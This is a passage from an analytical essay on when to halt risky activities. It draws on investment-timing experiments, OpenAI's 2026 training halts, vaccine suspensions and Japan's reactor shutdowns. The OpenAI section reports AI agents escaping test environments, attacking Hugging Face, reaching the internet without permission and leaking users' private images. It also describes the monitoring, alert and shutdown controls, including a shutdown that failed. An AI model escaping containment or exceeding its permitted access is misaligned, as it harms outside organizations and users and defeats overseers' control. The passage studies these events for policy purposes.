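The models so far assume that decision-makers can work out the value of waiting. People facing a suspected breach would rely mostly on judgment, which could lead them to overvalue or undervalue waiting. Economists have tested such judgment in laboratory experiments since the 1990s, usually by giving volunteers a choice whose best answer the experimenters can calculate.

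### Whether expected news makes people more flexible

Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested Henry's theorem directly. Their student subjects made two choices in sequence, the first presented as choosing a portfolio and the second as an investment decision. As the theorem predicts, the students took a less irreversible position in the first choice when they expected more information before the second. Rauchs and Willinger concluded that the data strongly supported the irreversibility effect.

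A steady dislike of risk might also lead people to choose a flexible portfolio, but it would do so whether or not they expected news, so it could not explain the response to information on its own. Rauchs and Willinger also ran an experiment on attitudes to risk.

In a companion article in French, Willinger and Rauchs (1996) avoided specific assumptions about how people decide. They suggest that the effect can occur even when people do not maximise expected utility, the standard rule of weighting each outcome by its probability. This is encouraging, because few people would apply that rule exactly in a real decision.

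These results show whether people move towards flexibility when news is coming. People can do so and still commit too soon, and testing for that requires experiments that measure how long they wait.

### Investing too early

The best-known of these is by Oprea, Friedman and Anderson (2009), in *Learning to wait*. The subject watches the value of a project move up and down at random, with a tendency to rise, and can take it at any moment by paying a fixed cost. The investment is irreversible, and the opportunity may vanish without warning, so waiting is a gamble too. If V is the project's value and C its cost, the subject earns V − C by investing in time and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to invest as soon as the value reaches

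V* = (1 + w*)C

where w* depends on how fast the value tends to rise, how much it fluctuates and how likely the opportunity is to vanish.

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008), a later experiment that reused two of the settings, gives w* as about 0.5 in one and 0.8 in the other. A subject with a cost of 60 should therefore wait for a value of 90 in the first setting and 108 in the second. Taking the project at 70 would earn a sure profit of 10 but give up too good a chance of a larger one.

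Learning explains only part of this waiting. If the value rose at the same average rate without random movement, the formula would still give a threshold about 26% above cost in the first setting and 35% in the second. Roughly half of the required markup therefore comes from growth, and the rest from being able to respond to random changes in the value. The experiment thus tests real option value, of which quasi-option value is only one part.

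*A Laboratory Investigation of Deferral Options*, an earlier version of the 2009 paper, describes 69 subjects who each played 80 rounds. Subjects invested close to the right point on average when the best policy required only a small markup, but too early when it required a medium or large one. They waited longer in the settings where they should have, and by the last 20 rounds they had moved close to the best policy.

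Subjects in Oprea and colleagues' experiment adjusted too little when the investment's value became more volatile or the opportunity more likely to vanish. A company with the same weakness might treat releasing model weights too much like testing a model in a sealed environment, even though the case for waiting is far stronger before a release.

Second, the subjects reliably became more patient after losing money by investing too soon. Their reactions to missing an opportunity varied much more from person to person, but were stronger on average. If companies react similarly, one costly halt over a false alarm could make them too reluctant to halt again. They would also have far fewer chances to correct that mistake than someone who plays 80 rounds.

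Other experiments found similar results. According to Musshoff, Odening and colleagues, Yavas and Sirmans (2005) found that participants invested earlier than they should have, yet were willing to pay extra for an opportunity they could postpone. They seem to have valued the option to wait without fully using it. In *Does timing matter?*, Ihli, Maart-Noelck and Musshoff gave farmers decisions about starting and abandoning investments in agricultural technology. Real options theory predicted the farmers' behaviour better than classical investment theory did, though neither matched it exactly. The farmers took more account of the value of waiting as they repeated the investment decisions.

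### Waiting when a rival can get there first

Anderson and colleagues added competition. Their 72 subjects first played ten rounds alone, then 25 rounds in groups of three in which only the first to invest earned anything. Each subject had a private cost between 50 and 80. The best plan with rivals is to invest at a much smaller profit than when alone, because someone else will probably invest before the value gets very high.

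| | w* of about 0.5 | w* of about 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best value at which to invest alone, for an average cost of 65 | 98 | 117 |
| Median value at which subjects invested alone | About 80 | About 87 |
| Equilibrium value with two rivals, for the same cost | At most 70 | At most 70 |
| Median value at which subjects invested with rivals | 66–67 | 66–67 |

Rivalry removed most of the waiting, as theory predicts. It also removed the difference between the two settings, so subjects with rivals barely responded to how much they would have gained by waiting without rivals.

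With practice, subjects competing against rivals invested sooner, whereas those in the solo experiment learned to wait longer. In the rounds where the value climbed highest, which give the cleanest data, competing subjects at first invested when the value was about 7 or 8 points above cost, close to the equilibrium for people who always add the same markup. By the final competitive round, the markup had shrunk to about 4 points in one setting and 3 in the other, according to Anderson and colleagues' fitted trends, so subjects were investing sooner than the equilibrium required.

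This supports Tan's account of a race for a single prize, but it hardly tests Fudenberg and Koh's more hopeful account. In their model, firms hold back because each can see the other pull ahead and can respond. In the laboratory, the computer reshuffled the groups every round, and subjects learned what their rivals had done only after the round ended. There was also no shared disaster, and the losers just earned nothing. An experiment on pacing would need stable groups, moves that rivals can see, and a loss that falls on everyone.

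### Holding on to a losing project

People may start projects too early, but experiments have found that they abandon them too late. In *Holding on for too long?*, Sandri, Schade and colleagues (2010) asked entrepreneurs and other people when to close a project and collect the resale value of its assets. Closing is irreversible and earnings may recover, so some delay makes sense. Most participants seemed to understand this, but they kept loss-making projects going for longer than the option to wait could justify. Entrepreneurs behaved much like the other participants.

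*Inertia in disinvestment decisions* (Musshoff, Odening and colleagues, 2012) repeated the design online with 63 farmers, who each played 20 rounds. In each round, a project first earned 1,000 points a period. Its earnings rose or fell every period after that with equal probability, by 200 points for some farmers and 500 for others. A farmer could close the project at any time for 11,000 points and had to close it by the tenth period.

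At the experiment's interest rate of 10%, those 11,000 points would earn 1,100 a period, more than the project did at the start. A farmer who ignored the option to wait would therefore usually have closed the project immediately. A risk-neutral farmer who considered that option should initially have kept the project open unless earnings fell below 858 points with the smaller swings or 495 with the larger ones. With the smaller swings, a first drop to 800 was therefore enough reason to close. The limits rose as the final period approached because less time remained for earnings to recover.

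After adjusting for each farmer's attitude to risk, Musshoff and colleagues calculated that the best time to close was period 4.4 on average, but the farmers closed in period 6.2. They closed too late in 52% of rounds, too early in 22% and at the best time in 26%. If they had ignored the option to wait, they would have closed in period 0.4, so most of their delay was justified and less than two periods of it was excessive.

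The same farmer often closed too early in one round and too late in another, which the averages don't show. Musshoff and colleagues simulated a simple rule, closing after two losses in a row, and it produced errors of similar size and spread, so the variation need not mean that farmers chose at random. The farmers got no feedback on their payoffs after a trial round, so they had little chance to improve.

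The experiment does not identify what caused the extra delay. Musshoff and colleagues mention several possible causes, including the sunk-cost fallacy (continuing because of what one has already spent), a preference for the status quo and, for farmers, attachment to farming. More risk-averse farmers closed sooner, by about 0.4 periods for each additional safe choice they made on a standard test with ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. In another experiment on postponed decisions, Schade and Snir's *A lab test on the decision not to decide*, risk aversion also helped predict what people did, as did their style of handling the stress of a decision.

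### Calling a halt and lifting it

Publishing model weights is an irreversible investment, and the experiments suggest that a company would tend to go ahead before enough evidence had arrived, especially with a rival close behind. Companies left to themselves would then call halts too rarely. Inertia could also make them too reluctant to halt an agent already in use, because carrying on is the status quo. Some of the farmers' delay in closing projects was rational because they could never reopen them, but a company that can resume after a halt has less reason to delay.

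These experiments cannot settle what would happen once a halt was in place, because none of the subjects had a halt to lift. The halt would then be the status quo, and inertia might keep it going after evidence had dispelled the suspicion about the agent. A regulator that had staked its reputation on the suspicion could be particularly slow to lift it. But subjects in the investment experiments also started out waiting, and they invested too soon. People may like to have a project running, and so start it early and close it late, which would fit both sets of results. If so, a company that profits from its agent would lift a halt too early, and the risk of lifting it too late would come mainly from officials who lose little while the agent is idle.

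The small sums of money also make it hard to generalize from the size of the errors. Anderson and colleagues paid five cents a point in the solo rounds. By their formula, a subject with a cost of 60 in the first setting could expect about 26 cents a round from waiting until the value reached the optimal 90, and 22 cents from investing at 75, so a subject who demanded only half the optimal markup lost about four cents a round. Musshoff and colleagues offered more, between 300 and 1,000 euros, but paid it to only one randomly chosen farmer.

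Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that higher stakes do not always lead people to take option value into account. *Option Value Neglect*, a study of centralised college admissions, includes a field experiment in which about half of applicants, and especially disadvantaged students, decided as though their later options had no value. A college place matters far more than the few cents at stake in the laboratory, but choosing where to apply is quite different from judging when to act.

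The subjects also had an easier problem than any company would. Musshoff and colleagues told the farmers the probabilities, the interest rate and the closing value, and the farmers received news every period without having to look for it. In a suspected breach, someone has to estimate the probabilities and run the investigation. Subjects decided alone, whereas in a company, engineers, lawyers and executives would argue about the decision, which might correct one person's haste or let the most impatient person determine the timing.

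None of the timing experiments included a catastrophe. Anderson and colleagues' software blocked subjects from investing at a loss, so anyone who invested too early just made a smaller profit. A company that releases a dangerous model too early could cause enormous harm, and fear of that might make it much more patient than a student waiting for a few more points. But it might be no more patient if it thought the harm unlikely or expected others to bear most of it.

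## What the AI training halts of 2026 show

OpenAI twice stopped part of its own research in 2026, first in late July and again on September 20. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company had never before paused any of its development over safety concerns. The two halts are a useful check on the theory because the stakes were far higher than in laboratory experiments, although most of what outsiders know about them comes from OpenAI.

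### The halt of July and August

In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident on July 5. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company discovered on July 20 that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face, and moved to shut the swarm down.

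OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a second trigger for the halt. An upcoming model called Astra, which played no part in the attack, showed early signs of reaching the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The company's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards while such a model is in development, even if the company doesn't plan to release it. Fortune describes this as a commitment to pause until the safeguards are ready.

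It is hard to tell which trigger mattered more. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack specifically. But Kahn dates the start of the training pause to late July, and OpenAI determined only on August 7 that Astra might be Critical. The pause seems to have begun before that determination, though perhaps not before the first signs that led to it.

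OpenAI did not stop everything at once or for the same length of time. It treated four kinds of work differently. (Inference means running a model, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model earns rewards for good results.)

| Work | What OpenAI did | Position on August 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference in research runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access | Stopped it immediately after the attack | Some runs back under new controls, others awaiting changes |
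| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Stopped it for two weeks | Pause over |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Put it on hold | Still on hold |
| Astra and hacking-related research | Required the strictest safeguards | Some running, much still paused |

A limited, more secure way to run code came back first. Staff then reviewed the remaining work case by case, and prioritized safety and alignment research (alignment means making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight) when moving work to the new environments. This order makes sense if the purpose of a halt is to learn, because safety research is most likely to show whether the other work can resume.

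### The halt of September

On September 20 an agent in training reached the internet without permission and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Kahn, it was the first unauthorized internet access OpenAI had reported since it announced tighter security in August.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Micah Carroll, a member of OpenAI's safety staff quoted by Kahn, described the scope more broadly, as all inference for those models. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers ran as usual, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

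OpenAI set no end date for the pause. It said it would resume training after confirming that the gap in its network restrictions was closed and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes a looser condition, that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition depends on the company's own confidence, which outsiders can't check, though they could in principle check whether the gap is closed. OpenAI also said it expected to pause again as AI develops.

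It resumed on October 1, after 11 days. By then its engineers had investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞. Frontier training, meaning the training of the most advanced models, now takes place without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. (That article, from the Reuters news agency, dates the incident to September 2, but OpenAI's own incident report gives September 20.)

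According to both TechSpot and 北京商报, OpenAI decided not to resume the run in which the agent escaped and planned a new run with additional work on alignment. The new run would not necessarily start from scratch. Reinforcement learning normally begins with a model that has already gone through a long and expensive earlier stage of training, and a new run could reuse that model. Neither article specifies how far back OpenAI went.

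### The 30-minute rule

In August OpenAI also described a standing rule for stopping individual activities. Automated monitors check research models as they work, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. If the monitors identify a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If staff cannot prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

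The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. It also sets a deadline instead of a probability, so staff don't have to agree under time pressure on how likely a breach is. The farmers kept unprofitable projects open too long, which suggests why a deadline might be useful. A false alarm should do little harm, because engineers can usually resume a single run.

September's incident was an early test of this system, with mixed results. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. Then the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot. If the alert was top priority, the rule called for a pause roughly 45 minutes after the behavior began.

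The importance of those two extra hours depends on how quickly a breach causes harm. Suppose a real breach has a 10% chance of causing harm in each hour that the model runs. The chance that harm occurs before a pause at 45 minutes is about 8%, and the chance that it occurs before a stop at nearly three hours is about 25%. The delay would hardly matter for a fault that takes weeks to do damage.

OpenAI's later plans depend less on quick decisions by staff. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28 during the second halt, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This extends the same burden of proof from a single alert to a whole run. By November 18, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had also built automatic pauses into its research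 systems. A job now stops without human approval if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞. When staff order a stop, a central control system cuts off the models' output within 35 seconds. The output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable.

The central system acts on the machinery that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop into a program. Automatic pauses will also interrupt some runs that a person would have cleared. That is worth accepting when a pause affects a single run, but it would be much less so if one alert could stop the whole company's research for days. Automatic pauses also don't prevent people from leaving a halt in place for too long.

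### Suspicion and repair

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the closest match to the earlier example. On August 7, OpenAI suspected that the model might be Critical, and by September 1, 25 days later, it had concluded that the model was. In the meantime, it paused much of the work on Astra and let the rest continue under its strictest safeguards.

The policy allows models at the Critical level if the safeguards are good enough. Continuing to develop such a model without those safeguards would have breached it. The suspicion proved correct, so a company that had ignored it would have spent those weeks violating its own policy. However, one confirmed suspicion does not show how often such suspicions are right.

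OpenAI reached its conclusion partly by running more evaluations, which it could not have done with Astra switched off. This was learning by doing, and a complete halt would have delayed the answer. Similarly, before committing to its largest planned run, the company carried out smaller training runs to study the models' behavior and check its safeguards. This is close to Freeman's idea of token development.

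The halts that followed the two escapes fit the option-value argument less well, because OpenAI already knew that its agents had got out. It did not know what other weaknesses remained or whether its repairs would hold. It spent some of the time investigating these questions, but much of it building stronger barriers. Quasi-option value covers only the benefit of learning, and a halt for repairs can be worthwhile even if the company learns nothing new.

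The possibility of repair makes an investigation more valuable. In the earlier example, a flagged agent earned nothing because the company stopped it for good. Suppose the company could instead repair it for 4 and then earn the usual 10. Flags come up in 17% of cases, so the option to repair would add about 1 to the value of halting, raising it from 4.5 to 5.5. But a company that continued while investigating could make the same repair after a flag, so the option to repair is not by itself a reason to prefer either halting or continuing.

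### Which acts were irreversible

The earlier ranking of AI acts listed training as mostly reversible, provided that the resulting model stayed secure. OpenAI's incidents cast doubt on that condition. A model that can break out of its training environment can reach outside systems without permission, and nobody can undo an intrusion into another company's systems or take back leaked data. Kahn reports that in some incidents OpenAI's agents leaked private images from ChatGPT users to the internet. The chance that harm comes before the evidence, h, was therefore much higher for training with tools than it would be for a sealed system.

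This helps explain the unusual scope of the September halt, in which OpenAI stopped internal research but left its public products running. Internal use was the riskier of the two, contrary to what one would normally expect, because unreleased models have not finished their safety training and the gap was in the barriers around the research systems. Stopping only the agent that had escaped would have left a way out for the other models behind the same barriers. Keeping ChatGPT available also made the halt less disruptive, because customers lost nothing in the short term.

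Releasing Astra was a separate decision, though Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the pause in development could delay any future release. A product that runs on OpenAI's own computers is easier to withdraw than published weights, but withdrawing it would not undo any hacking customers had already done with it.

### What OpenAI learned from stopping

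About a month after OpenAI announced its new controls, the September incident exposed another gap that had outlasted the first halt, like the missed breaches in the earlier example. Kahn concludes that the improvements after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. The first halt still helped, because OpenAI used it to extend its monitoring, and monitoring detected the September escape within 15 minutes.

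OpenAI may have missed vulnerabilities during the second halt too. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, said on October 22 that they had found several new ones in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL. If OpenAI did not know about these on October 1, it resumed training with weaknesses that it might have found during a longer halt. OpenAI has since started a campaign to look for more.

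OpenAI could probably have obtained much of this evidence without halting. It published its technical report on the July attack on August 26, after the two-week training pause had ended, so at least the last part of the investigation took place while models were training. Its most capable models now test the barriers continuously, alongside normal research. On this evidence, the main benefit of the halts was to prevent further harm while people investigated and made repairs. That is still a good reason to halt if h is high, and it is the benefit that the general condition measures.

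If so, OpenAI may have missed its best opportunity to halt. On July 5, like the company in the example, it had a security incident whose full extent it did not know. Fifteen days later, it found the swarm attacking Hugging Face. It is unclear how much OpenAI shut down during those 15 days, or how much of the damage the agents did then. If they did most of it after July 5, a broad halt that day would have been worth more than the training pause that began in late July.

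### What the halts cost

OpenAI has acknowledged that its effort to meet its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The two-week pause was only part of that effort, and some of the engineering would have been necessary even without it. In November the company also said that its pause in training and evaluation had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

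The only figure OpenAI has disclosed is for monitoring, which uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it covers. Over a year, that equals about 73 days of that inference. The two halts together lasted about 25 days, so even if all the affected chips had stood idle, a year of monitoring would take up nearly three times as much of this computing power as the halts did. The chips were probably not all idle, since *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company shifted resources towards safety in August.

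This comparison leaves out the cost of delay, which may be much larger than the cost of the chips. But it shows that continuing under close watch has a running cost, which the earlier example left out. OpenAI pays for monitoring every day, even when nothing goes wrong.

OpenAI permanently lost the weeks of research and the work that went into the abandoned September run. It is doubtful that the halt caused the loss of the run, though, because OpenAI abandoned it over what the agent had done and might have done so even if it had stopped only that run. Neither halt destroyed the wider project, so q, the chance that a halt ends the project for good, appears to have been low for a large company that stopped for two weeks or less. It might have been higher for a small company with one product.

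OpenAI has not disclosed how much the halts cost, how many chips stood idle or how long its releases were delayed. It also has not given a false-alarm rate for its monitors, which would show how often the 30-minute rule interrupts harmless work. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can calculate whether either halt was worthwhile.

OpenAI had reasons to stop besides safety, so its choice does not establish that it expected the safety benefits to exceed the costs. The July attack led to a Senate investigation, as TechSpot notes, and a public halt may have reassured politicians and customers whether or not it improved safety. OpenAI also had some control over what outsiders learned. Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, and Kahn reports that OpenAI did not reply to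 questions about it. METR and Redwood Research provided some outside scrutiny by publishing their own reports on the July attack.

There is also no comparable company that saw the same signs and carried on, so if nothing serious happened during the halts, they may have worked or nothing would have happened anyway. Companies that ignored a warning without harm have little reason to disclose it, so the known cases are unlikely to be typical.

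### Anthropic and the White House

Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, said in August that it did not need such a pause because its safeguards prevent the kinds of misbehavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In terms of the general condition, this is a claim that a breach is unlikely and that a company with good enough safeguards can continue while it investigates. The reasoning is sound if the safeguards are as good as Anthropic said.

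Anthropic's own record gives some reason for doubt. TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted its agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organizations. 北京商报 attributes the escapes to badly configured networks in tests with outside partners, so they may be weaker evidence of how Anthropic trains its models. The newspaper adds, without citing a source, that Anthropic then moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused nonessential training. If that is true, the two companies behaved more alike than their public positions suggest.

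In February 2026, Anthropic had also rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' report on the Astra delay. A company that expects its safeguards to work gives up little by promising to halt if they fail, so removing the promise makes more sense if the company fears having to halt alone.

President Donald Trump objected to slowing down on different grounds. He said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that people who wanted it to were trying to stop progress because the country was far ahead of China. Condon reports that Trump considers fears about AI overblown, though he had just agreed with China's president to share information on AI's dangers.

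Losing some of a country's lead over its rivals is a real drawback of a halt, but if the closest rival is about a year behind, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a nationwide stop of 25 days would use up only about 7% of that lead. OpenAI's halts used up less of the US lead than that, because other American companies could keep working. Trump's objection is therefore much stronger against a long slowdown than against a two-week interim halt.

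The government played a small part in the Astra delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans. If the government keeps refusing to slow AI development, American companies will have to decide for themselves when to halt. A company that halts alone will bear most of the burden, while everyone benefits if the halt prevents a disaster.

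## What vaccine suspensions and reactor shutdowns cost

OpenAI has disclosed too little about its 2026 halts for outsiders to work out whether they did more good than harm. Some halts in medicine and energy are much better documented, since officials count doses, cases and deaths, and economists have had years to study the results. European countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine in March 2021, and the United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine a month later. Most of these vaccine halts lasted a week or two. Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and most of them have never restarted.

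### AstraZeneca in Europe

By March 10, 2021, regulators had received reports of 30 people with blood clots among about 5 million Europeans who had taken the AstraZeneca vaccine (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022, *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) said that clots were no more common among them than in the general population, and the World Health Organization advised countries to keep vaccinating while experts reviewed the data. Even so, 17 EU countries had suspended the vaccine by March 16, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. Two days later the EMA declared the vaccine safe to use, and most countries resumed the following week.

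That verdict did not account for the real danger, a rare syndrome in which clots form even though the blood is short of platelets, the cell fragments that help it clot. A count of all clots was unlikely to reveal the syndrome, because ordinary clots far outnumbered these. In April, after most of the halts had ended, 12 of the 28 countries in Jain and Lorgelly's study restricted the vaccine's use in younger people. Denmark and Norway, which are not in the study, never resumed using it.

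Many experts feared that the halts would put people off vaccination. This is hard to test, because people heard about the clots and the halts at almost the same time. Jain and Lorgelly tried to separate the two effects by comparing 19 countries that paused and resumed with nine that never paused. People in both groups heard about the clots, but only those in the first group saw their own government pause the vaccine. After adjusting for vaccine supply, Jain and Lorgelly estimated that pausing lowered the share of adults with a first dose by 0.52 percentage points and the share with both doses by 1.49 points. Neither effect was statistically significant, nor was any effect on uptake of the AstraZeneca vaccine alone.

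This does not prove that the halts did no harm. The reported p-value for first doses (0.86) implies a margin of error of almost six points either way, so the data are compatible with a drop of five points. Uptake may also be a poor measure of confidence while doses are scarce, since someone else can take the dose that a nervous person refuses. People in the nine comparison countries also knew about the halts, and if the halts frightened everyone in Europe equally, this method would find no effect.

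Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker (2023), in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy*, avoided the problem of neighbouring countries by treating the EU as a whole and tracking vaccination intentions week by week. About a quarter of the more than 35,000 people surveyed said they were unlikely to get vaccinated. That share rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspensions, but most of the increase soon disappeared. The rise came almost entirely from people with little trust in science. Their hesitancy rose by over 8 percentage points relative to that of people with high trust, which hardly changed.

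But this method cannot separate the effect of the halts from that of the news about clots, so its estimate may include fear that the clots would have caused anyway. Jain and Lorgelly's method may instead understate the effect, because it may miss fear that spread across borders. Carrieri and colleagues describe a study by Petersen and others, based on daily surveys in eight Western countries, which suggests that part of the rise in hesitancy was a response to suspensions elsewhere. Agosti and others compared countries that suspended the vaccine with countries that did not and found a modest rise in hesitancy. Overall, the evidence suggests that halts of about a week caused a small and mostly temporary loss of confidence.

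### Johnson & Johnson in the United States

The American halt began on April 13, 2021, after six people who had taken the Johnson & Johnson vaccine developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with low platelets. It ended ten days later, when an advisory committee voted 10–4 to resume vaccination for all adults with a new warning. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) reports that by April 21 officials had confirmed 15 cases of the syndrome among about 8 million doses. Thirteen of the patients were women aged 18 to 49, and three of the 15 had died.

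The committee also had estimates of what a million doses would do over the following month.

| Group | Hospital admissions prevented | COVID-19 deaths prevented | Clotting cases expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 297 | 6 | 7 |
| Women 50 and over | 2,454 | 394 | 1 |
| Men 18–49 | 272 | 6 | 1 |
| Men 50 and over | 2,821 | 471 | 0 |

A fifth of the known clotting patients had died, so seven cases would mean one or two deaths. Even for women under 50, the vaccine would therefore prevent several deaths for each one it caused. For people over 50, the benefits clearly outweighed the risks.

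In the same assessment, officials estimated that resuming at half the earlier pace would reach 9.8 million people in six months and prevent between 586 and 1,435 deaths, while causing about 26 clotting cases. If the effects are proportional to the number of doses, the roughly 1.1 million doses held back during the ten-day halt would have prevented about 65 to 160 deaths and caused about three clotting cases. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because many people could get the same vaccine later or take a different one.

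In hindsight, the halt directly protected hardly anyone. People who came back for the same vaccine faced the same small risk of clots a few days later, and those who never got vaccinated avoided that risk but gave up far greater protection. The benefit came from what people learned. Younger women could choose another vaccine, and doctors knew not to give heparin, a common treatment for clots, to patients with the clotting syndrome. Some of this did not require a halt, since officials sent doctors advice on recognising and treating the syndrome on the day the halt began.

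Officials could not know this on April 13, however. The six reports might have been the first of hundreds, and the count more than doubled in eight days. A short halt was a defensible precaution, even though the count never reached the hundreds.

Willingness to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell from 49% before the halt to 19% by April 19, according to MacNeil and colleagues. Polls on vaccination in general gave conflicting results. In one, 40% of people said they were more likely to take a COVID-19 vaccine than a month earlier, while in another about half of unvaccinated people said they were less likely to take any brand. The whole country stopped using the vaccine at once, so researchers had no comparison group like the nine European countries.

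*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* compares large online surveys from before, during and after the halt. Hesitancy among unvaccinated people was already rising before the halt, kept rising during it and then levelled off. The earlier rise suggests that the halt was not the only cause, but the surveys cannot show what would have happened if officials had published the clotting reports and continued vaccinating. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, used counterfactual questions to estimate the change in hesitancy. This approach depends on people knowing how they would otherwise have felt. They also found that the public did not fully understand the official explanation.

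### Japan's reactors

After the Fukushima accident, the Japanese government ordered urgent shutdowns in areas with high earthquake risk and gradually suspended the other reactors as public concern grew. By May 2012 every reactor was off. Japan had been getting about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power, and it replaced this mostly with imported fossil fuels. The replacement cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65% of Japan's GDP.

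Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, examined how the shutdown affected deaths in cold weather through electricity prices. At the time, each region had a single power company, which needed government permission to raise its prices. Some regions had relied on nuclear power for 44% of their electricity and others hardly at all, so prices rose by different amounts. Between January 2011 and December 2014, they rose 38% in the Tokyo region but only 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power. Because this dependence dated from before the accident, Neidell and colleagues could treat the price differences much like an experiment.

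The study covered 21 large Japanese cities from 2007 to 2014. A 10% price increase lowered household electricity use by about 3%, with a delay of one or two months, because people usually learned about a new price from their bill. The response was clearest in winter, when most homes rely on electricity for heat. Each additional day below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by about 0.7% compared with a mild day, and higher prices increased that effect. Prices had no detectable effect on deaths at milder temperatures, as one would expect if the cause was a lack of heating.

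Neidell and colleagues attribute 320 deaths a year in these cities to the higher prices, or 1,280 over four years. The cities contain 28% of Japan's population, so scaling up gives more than 4,500 deaths nationwide if people elsewhere faced the same temperatures and reacted to prices in the same way. The temperature assumption matters because Sapporo, the study's only city on the northern island of Hokkaido, has about 2,000 freezing hours a year, while the study's cities in Kyushu, in the south, have about 29.

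For comparison, they cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, or 1,362 in total. The 1,280 deaths they measured are slightly fewer, so their conclusion that the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on the national figure, as they say in a shorter version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2020). The toll from the disaster has also grown. Fukushima Prefecture's *Damage caused by the 2011- earthquake and tsunami* (2019) counts 2,268 disaster-related deaths, though some may have had more to do with the earthquake and tsunami than with the reactors.

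The comparison does not show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because turning off other reactors could only prevent new accidents, not save people who died because of the 2011 one. On the national estimate, the shutdown would have had to prevent roughly two or three more accidents like Fukushima within four years to prevent as many deaths as it caused. That seems very unlikely, even to someone who had just seen one happen. However, an accident also drives people from their homes and contaminates land, as Neidell and colleagues acknowledge, and a future one could be much worse.

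The study's findings are stronger evidence against the length of the shutdown than against the decision to stop. Power companies had to cut costs before they could apply for higher prices, so the large price increases came mainly between 2012 and 2014. A halt of a few months, with inspections first at the plants most exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis, would have avoided most of the winter deaths that the study measures.

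*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) argues that looking only at prices misses most of the effect. He and Tanaka estimate that higher prices explain just 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use. The rest came largely from government campaigns, which asked people to use fans instead of air conditioning where possible and otherwise to set it to 28°C. The government gave regions different summer electricity-saving targets, including 15% around Tokyo in 2011 and none in Okinawa. He and Tanaka found that extreme temperatures, especially heat, killed more people where the targets were higher. They estimate almost 7,710 early deaths a year, nearly seven times the annual rate implied by Neidell and colleagues' national figure.

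Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues (2017) found the opposite in *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster*. Using data from 2008 to 2012, they compared deaths in hot weather before and after the earthquake. Heat-related deaths fell by 5% to 9% in the 15 prefectures that cut their electricity use most, with little change elsewhere. People may have taken more care in the heat after being told to use less air conditioning, and a before-and-after comparison could not separate that from the effect of the cuts. He and Tanaka's design is stronger because it uses different regional targets over several years, but the two results differ too much to treat the figure of 7,710 as settled. Neither study contradicts the finding about winter prices.

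### How the halts compare

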